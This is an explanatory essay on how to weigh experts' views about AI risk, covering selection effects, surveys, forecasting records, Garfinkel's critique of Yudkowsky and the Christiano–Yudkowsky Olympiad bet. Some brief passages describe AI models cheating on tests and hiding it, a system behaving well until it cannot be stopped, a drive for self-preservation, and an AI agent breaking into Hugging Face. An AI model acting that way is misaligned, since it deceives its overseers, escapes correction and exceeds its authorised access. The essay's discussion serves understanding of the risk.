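Bostrom and colleagues offer a rule for people who still disagree but could each act alone. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone and who each estimate the value of an irreversible step. If any of them can take it alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. Suppose the step is harmful, with a value of −1, and each person's estimate has a typical error of 1. A single person would take it about 16% of the time. With five people, at least one would take it about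 58% of the time, even though none of them is reckless.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" argues that when any member of a group could act alone and the members disagree about whether to act, each should be less willing to do so than their own judgement suggests. A developer who is sure that a new system is safe, while most well-informed colleagues think it dangerous, should hesitate to release it. The principle also applies to one person who could wreck a project that everyone else supports. Someone convinced that AI will soon kill everyone should be just as hesitant to sabotage a laboratory. They can still hold that belief and argue for it in public.

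## What years of engagement with a subject show

Long engagement with a subject makes a person's view more credible if they had real chances during those years to discover that they were wrong, and would have said so. Without such chances, the years show mainly that the person knows the arguments. Time spent on the question is therefore not enough to tell a novice which experts to trust about AI risk. Some people have worried about AI professionally since the early 2000s, and some of their critics have spent even longer building it.

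### Why time can count in a view's favour

Hard arguments take time because a newcomer's first objection usually has a reply, and the reply often has an objection of its own. For example, many people with technical training naturally suppose that an advanced AI could just give advice. Holden Karnofsky defended this idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. He called this kind of system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which works out the best action and then takes it.

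Karnofsky had already heard three replies and had an answer to each. The replies were that an AI that rewrote its own code might turn into an agent, that a tool might need to act to gather data, and that developers might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. On the last, he thought that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would also be too impatient to use a theory of how to make it safe, so security measures would help more than theory. Someone who has followed an exchange like this for several steps can judge it better than someone who has just thought of the first step.

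A new subject may also have no better-qualified people to consult. Karnofsky (2016), who then led Open Philanthropy, concluded in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no academic field was yet "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. The subject mixed technical and social questions and did not fit naturally into any branch of computer science. In a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he added that he knew of nobody who had "clearly put more thought into the relevant issues" than the philosopher Nick Bostrom or certain staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was formerly the Singularity Institute, and Nate Soares is now its president.

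This is a good reason not to count the silence of eminent computer scientists against an idea. If they were about as likely to stay silent if AI was dangerous as if it wasn't, their silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it isn't evidence for the idea either.

Karnofsky was also judging how much these people had thought, which is different from how often they were right. He recalled that in MIRI's earlier years its staff seemed to take seriously the possibility that they would build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has since argued that people defer too much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker. Karnofsky's judgement is also ten years old, and a reader today has many more people to consult. The Delphi study of late 2025 alone drew on 272 experts.

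### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first met people who worried about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He found the idea interesting but thought himself unqualified to judge it. He thought the most important fact about MIRI was that few people with relevant expertise supported it, which suggested to him that experts knew of strong counterarguments.

In 2011 Karnofsky began to study the subject more seriously, and at first this made him more sceptical. He had long supposed that his objections might come from ignorance. In 2012, after many discussions with MIRI's supporters and well-informed outsiders, he wrote that he now thought the objections were sound and that MIRI had published no clear answer to them. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the objections were either correct or still lacked a clear written answer.

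His scepticism differed from LeCun's. He doubted MIRI's plan and its assumption that advanced AI would have to be an agent. He thought that even if MIRI built an AI it believed to be safe, and 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the argument for its safety, the chance of disaster would still be more than 90% if MIRI switched it on.

Karnofsky's explanation for the experts' silence could be tested, and it turned out to be wrong. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They seemed largely uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but they did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared the next year. According to the Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot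 of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make his argument about tools and agents. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had assumed did not exist.

He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. He thought this method might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Companies now sell agents, and OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so at least that part of the question has been answered.

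Karnofsky had been in contact with the subject for eight years, but he attributes the change in his views mainly to new observations. Time alone did little, as it did for the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who barely changed their views even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the question. His history is good evidence that he was open to changing his mind, but weaker evidence about AI, because much of what he learned was that other people had no hidden refutation.

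Part of the change was also social. As Karnofsky came to think better of the effective altruism community, he became more inclined to believe its arguments were careful, and its early attention to AI risk became one reason he thought better of it. Trust in a group and belief in its claims can strengthen each other without any new evidence for the claims. He wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind, and that he still had a good deal of sympathy for people who held his old view.

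He now works at Anthropic on its policy for handling increasingly capable systems, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He would have much more to lose today than in 2012 if he decided that worrying about AI risk was a mistake. His change of mind before 2016 is therefore better evidence of a reasoned position than his keeping the same view since.

### Familiarity and concern in surveys

One person's history may be unusual, but surveys can compare people who know the subject well with people who don't. For his survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers. About two-thirds of the answers came from academic researchers, and only about ten answers came from AI safety researchers. Field asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. The survey found two broad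 views of AI among experts.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the large 2023 survey that gave a median risk of 5%. They also asked the researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. The table compares the more and less engaged respondents in each survey.

| Survey | Answer | More engaged | Less engaged |
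|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment | 9% | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome if machines outperform humans at every task | 5% | 5% |
| Field | Agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 15% | 41% |
| Field | Agree that future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 29% | 41% |

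In Field's rows, the more engaged respondents are those who knew a particular AI safety concept fairly well. For the row about turning AI off, the concept was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. For the row about tools, it was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

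Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers.

Knowing the vocabulary of AI safety may also be a sign of belonging to a community that already believes AI is dangerous. People who can define a "trine" are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but not knowing the word isn't why other people reject it. About half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, though most were unfamiliar with the term for it, so many of them had evidently picked up the idea without the term.

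Field also gave each person one of four short passages to read. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None of them clearly changed people's opinions. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings might have had some effect, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine learning than the others did, so each side can point to gaps in the other's knowledge.

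Grace and colleagues warn that their comparison is hard to interpret. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about AI risk a lot because it already worries them. The difference between 9% and 5% disappears on the broader question about outcomes, where the people who had thought more also gave a higher median chance of an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10%.

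Years spent in AI research are different from years spent thinking about AI risk. Grace and colleagues found that neither the length of researchers' careers nor how often their work was cited had a significant effect on when they expected machines to outperform humans at every task. But researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected this 11 years earlier than the rest.

### Who enters a field

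Specialists in AI risk agree with one another much more than the public agrees with them, but this can happen even if their argument is worthless. Suppose 1,000 people read a bad argument that some disaster is coming, and it persuades 50 of them. Forty of those 50 start working to prevent the disaster. Only 10 of the other 950 join them, perhaps out of curiosity or because someone offered them a job. Of the 50 specialists in the new field, 80% believe the argument, compared with 5% of everyone who has read it.

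Nobody in this example learned anything after the first reading, so the difference between 80% and 5% is a selection effect, meaning it comes entirely from who entered the group.

A much better argument would have produced a similar survey result. If it had persuaded 200 readers instead of 50, and people had joined the field at the same rates, the field would have 160 members who accepted the argument and about eight who did not. Agreement would have risen only from 80% to 95%.

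When most specialists entered a field already holding a view, an outsider should give little weight to the percentage who agree with it, whether it is 80% or 95%. This selection is not evidence that the view is false. Nearly everyone who studies volcanoes thinks eruptions are dangerous, and most of them thought so before they enrolled.

People also enter or avoid a field for reasons that have little to do with whether its claims are true. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports interviews with people in and around AI safety. One interviewee, a graduate student in computer science, had disagreed with the field's arguments for a while because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Thinking about how much the welfare of future people matters persuaded him to work on the subject.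 He had changed his mind mainly about ethics, so it would be a mistake to count him as a technical expert won over by technical evidence.

A computer science professor told the researchers that he might work more on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would then lose his funding and support fewer students. So his absence from the field is not evidence that he examined its claims and rejected them.

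### Commitment and social reward

Someone who has spent fifteen years on a cause, and whose friends, salary and reputation come from it, has a lot to lose by deciding the cause was a mistake. They may not notice this pressure, but it might lead them to find objections less convincing than they would have in their first year, or to spend more effort answering critics than considering whether the critics are right.

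The incentives to take up a subject can change. Karnofsky's account suggests that AI researchers around 2013 risked looking foolish if they took the danger seriously. Later, funding gave people a reason to do so. Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023, including $14 million to MIRI, according to Taillandier and colleagues. Someone who took up the subject in 2005 probably gave up some standing to do so, while someone who took it up in 2022 could make a career of it. Starting early is therefore better evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person may still be wrong.

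### Why changes of mind and departures are better evidence

Changes of mind after people enter a field are more informative than the level of agreement, because selection into the field has already happened by then. Suppose that over ten years, 20 of the 40 believers in the earlier example decide that the argument fails and leave. Five of the 10 doubters also leave, for other work. The field now has 20 believers and five doubters, so surveys at the start and end of the decade would both find 80% agreement, even though half the original believers had abandoned the argument. Someone would have to trace the people who left to discover this.

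When people change their minds, the rate on each side matters, rather than the count. If a field had 40 believers and 10 doubters, and each member had a 10% chance of switching sides for no good reason, about four believers would become doubters and one doubter would become a believer. More people would turn against the argument than towards it only because more of them believed it to begin with. It would be much more informative if half the believers changed their minds and none of the doubters did.

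Some changes of mind are also stronger evidence than others. A doubter who comes to agree with his employer and most of his colleagues may have found a good reason, but agreeing also makes his life easier. A believer who stops believing may lose friends and a job, and people seldom risk that without a strong reason, so his change of mind is better evidence. His reason still matters more than what he risked, because outsiders can check it if he can say which premise failed.

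Departures are ambiguous because people leave jobs for many reasons, including money, illness and boredom. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he was alarmed about AI, so it would be wrong to count his resignation as a loss of belief. It is more useful to ask people who left the subject altogether what they now think of the argument.

### The same tests for career sceptics

Selection can also make AI developers look less worried about AI risk than computer scientists in general. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young computer scientists find the case for AI risk convincing, and 150 of those 200 decide not to build advanced AI. If the other 850 all build it, only 50 of them are worried. That is about 6% of the builders, compared with 20% of the original group, even though nobody has learned anything new.

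Kestin and Soares note that people's choice of career could lower AI researchers' estimates of the risk, although a better understanding of the technical difficulties could raise them. In Field's survey, respondents rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. These differences would fit people on both sides choosing careers that suited their existing views, but they would also appear if one group had learned something the others had not, so the averages cannot show which group is right.

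Sceptics can also be missing from survey evidence because they decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions because he thought they promoted the idea that AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague so that the topic would not affect who responded, and where they looked for bias they found none large enough to change the results much. But a vague invitation can't stop people from refusing once they have read the questions, as Dietterich did.

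A professional sceptic may be as committed as a professional pessimist. A columnist known for deflating claims about AI could lose readers by conceding that a claim was true, and an executive could lose investors by conceding that the product was dangerous. A commentator who dismissed AI in 2020 and was then surprised by its progress may have changed sides or stopped writing about it, and journalists looking for a sceptic in 2026 will not call. The sceptics they quote are mostly those who stayed sceptical, so their steadiness as a group is a poor guide to whether the evidence supports them.

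### When experience becomes skill

Experience is most valuable when it trains a person's judgement, which it does only under certain conditions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set these out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent, while Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement. They worked together to find out where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most points.

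Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for developing skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available signs reliably indicate what will happen, and people must be able to learn those regularities through practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting meets neither, because situations seldom repeat and the answers come late. People can feel just as confident in either case, so Kahneman and Klein advise against treating confidence as a sign of skill. They also point out that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others.

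For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Years of experience made hardly any difference to their accuracy. They did better than students, but they were about as accurate outside their specialities as within them. Their style of thinking mattered more than their experience, and those who drew on many different ideas and readily admitted doubt did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

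Mark Burgman and colleagues tested scientific and technical experts on factual questions for *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). The experts largely agreed about which of their colleagues would do best, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. Years of experience did not reliably predict it either.

Neither study was about AI, and both used questions with known answers, so they cannot show who is right about extinction. They do show that career length is a poor substitute for checking a person's accuracy, even where checking is possible. Grace and colleagues cite Tetlock's book when they warn that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known special skill at forecasting.

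The answers to their survey support this warning. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it did not give an even chance of their doing the same for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The wording of the question also affected the answers more than it would if the researchers had a trained sense of timing. Those who named the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task chose one about 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for particular years implied about 34.

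### Where AI risk gives feedback

Some work on AI risk meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. A researcher who trains a model to stop cheating on its tests can find out within days whether it still cheats, then change the method and try again. Someone who has done this for several years should be better than a newcomer at guessing which methods will fail. Security specialists get similar practice by trying to break into systems. The feedback is imperfect, since a model may have learned to hide its cheating, but researchers can sometimes discover this by testing the model another way.

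Forecasts of AI's abilities also get feedback, but more slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, says that scaling laws and trends in computing power provide real predictive information. Scaling laws are fairly regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. But leading tests of AI often become too easy within two years, so forecasters have to keep changing what they measure.

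The results so far suggest that many people expected slower progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. In late 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. The mathematical results that helped change Christiano's mind came within three years. A person who followed AI throughout this period had a chance to learn that their sense of timing was wrong, and it is reasonable to ask what they changed as a result.

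People who study the central question get no such feedback, because nobody has watched a series of superintelligent systems and counted how many escaped human control. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check whether people's probabilities are accurate. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. Two chess masters would usually agree about a lost position because both have learned from thousands of games what one looks like, but colleagues who have worked on AI for ten years have had no comparable experience of catastrophe to learn from.

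Experience with today's systems may help engineers if more capable ones fail in similar ways, but it could mislead them if a sufficiently capable system behaves well in every test until it can no longer be stopped. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about much the same question, and neither man's years in the field can settle it.

An outsider could therefore trust a veteran on some questions and not on others. Someone who has tested AI models for ten years deserves considerable trust on how often current models cheat, and some trust on how often next year's will. But their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 also depends on assumptions about systems that nobody has built, and they have had no more practice than anyone else at judging such assumptions.

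## Reading a forecaster's record

When some of a person's forecasts can already be checked, an outsider can compare them with the results instead of relying on the length of the person's career. The comparison is difficult because admirers and critics each remember the forecasts that support their view. A good record of predicting next year's AI models may also have little bearing on how well someone judges the risk of extinction.

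### Collecting and scoring the claims

Anyone checking a forecaster's record should choose the claims before looking at how they turned out. A commentator who answers forty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get about twenty right. An admirer could publish only the right answers and a critic only the wrong ones, and both lists would be accurate. A fairer method is to choose a source and a period, such as every interview the person gave between 2020 and 2024, and copy out each forecast with its date, wording and deadline.

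Many of these claims will be too vague to score, such as "AI will change medicine," which can hardly turn out false. A claim like "AI will read chest X-rays better than the average radiologist by the end of 2027" can be scored once someone specifies the test. The vague claims should stay on the list without a score. If only three of a person's fifty claims are clear, that person has a record of three forecasts. Ideally, whoever sorts the claims should not know the outcomes, because it is tempting to decide that a friend's failed forecast was too vague to count.

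The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a poor guide to very small probabilities, which matter a great deal in the dispute over AI risk. If an unlikely event happens, a person who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998 and a person who gave it 1% scores 0.980, though the second thought it ten times as likely. The logarithmic score separates them better. It is the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. The difference between two people's scores is therefore the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, and the ratio here is 10. In base 2, the difference is measured in bits,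 and each bit doubles the odds that the higher scorer's picture of the world is right rather than the other's.

A handful of forecasts proves little under either rule. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time in the long run will still get at least two wrong in about a quarter of sets of ten.

Scores also need a baseline. A person who predicts every year that there will be no world war will have an excellent record, but so would anyone who assumed that next year will resemble this one. The last and hardest step is to ask whether skill on resolved questions carries over to the one in dispute. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good short-term proxies are hard to find.

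### How the 2022 tournament turned out

The 2022 tournament on existential risk avoids several of these problems because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and put them to both superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

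However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

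AI progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four outcomes that later happened. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for secondary-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
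|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Each number in the last column is a likelihood ratio in the experts' favour. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be the product of the four, about 65. Someone who began undecided about which group understood AI progress better would then be more than 98% sure that the experts did.

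But the outcomes were not independent. Better language models raised the scores on all four tests, so a person who underestimated those models on one test was likely to underestimate them on all four. Suppose both groups had believed that all four outcomes would happen if AI progressed quickly and none would if it didn't, and that superforecasters gave fast progress a 10% chance while experts gave it 25%. The four results would then count as one event, and the ratio would be 2.5. The right ratio is probably between 2.5 and 65, but nobody can say where without knowing how each group thought the outcomes were connected.

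These four questions also come from the field where the experts did best. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines for taking carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both expected more change in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

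Even a ratio of 65 would be weak evidence about extinction, because it concerns how fast AI improves. The superforecasters mostly doubted later steps in the argument, which benchmark scores don't test. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The participants differed so little in accuracy that the analysis could have missed a weak link, but neither camp can use these results to claim that better forecasters share its view.

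The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts' forecast by a factor of 9, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only about 1.09. Forecasters who give low probabilities therefore gain credit slowly when they are right, and can lose it all on a single question.

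### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Most prominent people in the dispute never entered a tournament, so a reader has to piece their records together from essays and debates. Ben Garfinkel tried this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. His own estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI this century was in the low to middle single digits, which he still considered extremely high.

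Garfinkel's oldest example is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought that people would almost certainly misuse it, probably causing extinction. He wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Garfinkel grants that bringing up such an old prediction may be unfair, but thinks it is relevant because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current belief about AI.

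The second example is a prediction from 2001 that Yudkowsky's own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also planned a new programming language, Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language realistically could. The team never built such an AI, and Flare did not revolutionize programming.

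These are the two clearest failures, because both forecasts included dates. The third example, Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, is harder to score. Yudkowsky imagined a small team working on "a brain in a box in a basement" until a deep insight let them write an AI that could rewrite itself and would then rapidly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson suggested that this implied the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology, and that reaching the critical point might take years. Garfinkel thinks the forecast was extreme even with that correction, and that the arguments for it were weak, including the argument that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte.

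Hanson argued that computing power and data would matter more than Yudkowsky thought, and the history of AI since then fits Hanson's view better on that point. But Hanson's record is mixed. He praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts and rules by hand, which now looks like a dead end. The small-team part of Yudkowsky's story has failed for today's systems, which took huge amounts of computing power to train. The sudden-jump part is unsettled, because a jump could still come later.

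The next two examples are judgements about arguments, with no outcome to check. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the published case still had large gaps then, especially in its assumption that AI would advance very suddenly. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky relied on coherence arguments, which start from a theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of something. Rohin Shah and others objected that the theorem is little help in predicting how a future AI would behave, since one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something. A reader who rejects these criticisms has no reason to count either example against Yudkowsky.

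Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these failures into account. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but when he discusses his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he took so long to see that AI could be dangerous. He says much less about why he had been so confident of his dates.

### The replies, and Garfinkel's second thoughts

The most obvious objection is that Garfinkel looked only for failures. He called the examples "cherry-picked" himself and admitted that a full survey would give a better impression. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successful predictions. That is a reasonable answer if readers know both lists, but two one-sided lists don't give a success rate. Garfinkel also didn't collect anyone else's failures, and one could perhaps make a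 similar list for any public thinker.

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance, replied that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, while cautious people look good because they never make large claims. He thought Yudkowsky was often overconfident but still deserved more deference than almost anyone on the general direction of events. In his view, other people's judgement is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and exact probabilities matter less. Another commenter suggested moving towards "we're probably doomed" without adopting a 99% chance of doom.

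Garfinkel answered that being original is different from being well calibrated, so the first person to take an unpopular theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. That person may be attached to the theory, or may have been early only because they were confident before the evidence justified it. He thought that people who were persuaded later had given some evidence of an open mind, and cited Holden Karnofsky as an example.

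Whether the exact number matters depends on the decision. Shah gave the example of a donor choosing between AI and pandemics. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. At a 50% chance of doom from AI, it makes a difference in one future in two, so the pandemic work is worth 5,000 times as much. If the higher figure is 95%, which another commenter guessed might be Yudkowsky's real estimate, the factor is still 10. Ngo replied that a donor should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give the corrected view some weight, which would greatly shrink the difference. That is sensible advice, but the donor would need to know how overconfident Yudkowsky is, which his record is supposed to show.

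After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim about how much people should defer. In hindsight, he would have explained that his examples were the ones that came to mind after he had read a lot of old material, and he might have left out the coherence arguments. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also rejected a comparison with a teenager's silly school essay, because few teenagers start an organisation and spend years acting on what they wrote.

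Yudkowsky made two forecasts with specific dates about transformative technology, and both failed badly, so a reader has good reason not to adopt his near certainty just because it is his. Without a matching list of other researchers' forecasts, the reader can't tell whether he is less reliable than they are.

### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano later made forecasts that are much easier to score. In late 2021 they were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the contests at 4%.

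Christiano also wrote down in advance what he would conclude if he was wrong. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. At first he suggested that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter objected that neither had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's weights very little.

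Even this wager's terms could be disputed. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge it in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Developers had to build the system before the contest, keep to the human time limit of four and a half hours a day, and not make a hundred attempts and report only the best. There would be no partial credit. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, a slightly easier condition, and Christiano said he would have given that version about a 10% chance.

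In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest. Christiano therefore lost on the medal but was right about the hardest problem. He confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market paid out.

Christiano had already explained part of his error before the contest. He had competed at the Olympiad as a student, and thought he had overestimated how hard its problems were for a machine, as people often do with tasks in their own field. Yudkowsky had also picked the forecast of Christiano's that looked most wrong, which made it a poor sample of Christiano's judgement. But Christiano did not attribute the whole error to these causes, since public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what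 he expected.

Yudkowsky's victory was modest too. He had also thought gold unlikely, giving it a 16% chance. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave it 2.3%, so he did far better than they did, but on only one question. Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. On a slightly different exam, the same systems could have earned a different medal.

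The wager is better evidence of how the two men handle forecasts than of who is right about extinction. Christiano gave a number, said what would change his mind, and accepted the result. In November 2026 he warned that superintelligence might be only a year away, which goes far beyond the change he had promised, though he had much more evidence by then.

### A sceptic's predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. His best-known forecast is the title of a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title gives no measure or date, so the forecast is too vague to score. Readers who took it to mean that progress would stop can count it as a clear failure, because AI has improved enormously since then. But the essay was largely about reliability and reasoning, and Marcus can point out that language models still make things up.

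Marcus was much clearer two months later. Elon Musk had said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence did not exist by 2029. In an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk did not take the bet, which Marcus would have lost if AI could do three of the five.

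| What AI would not do in 2029 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on | In doubt: AI can answer questions about films, but the bet set no standard of accuracy |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot and motives | In doubt: models can take in a whole novel, and the argument is over "reliably" |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | The safest of the five, because it needs a capable robot as well as software |
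| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | In doubt: AI agents write programs of this length, but few human teams write bug-free ones |
| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | Close to lost: AI agents now do this for very long proofs, and only "any" leaves room for dispute |

With three years left, Marcus has not lost, but his position is much weaker than it was in 2022. The result may depend on how strictly a judge reads "reliably" and "bug-free". A critic who refuses to let Yudkowsky rescue his failed basement forecast by reinterpreting it should not let Marcus rescue his own by demanding a standard that people don't meet either.

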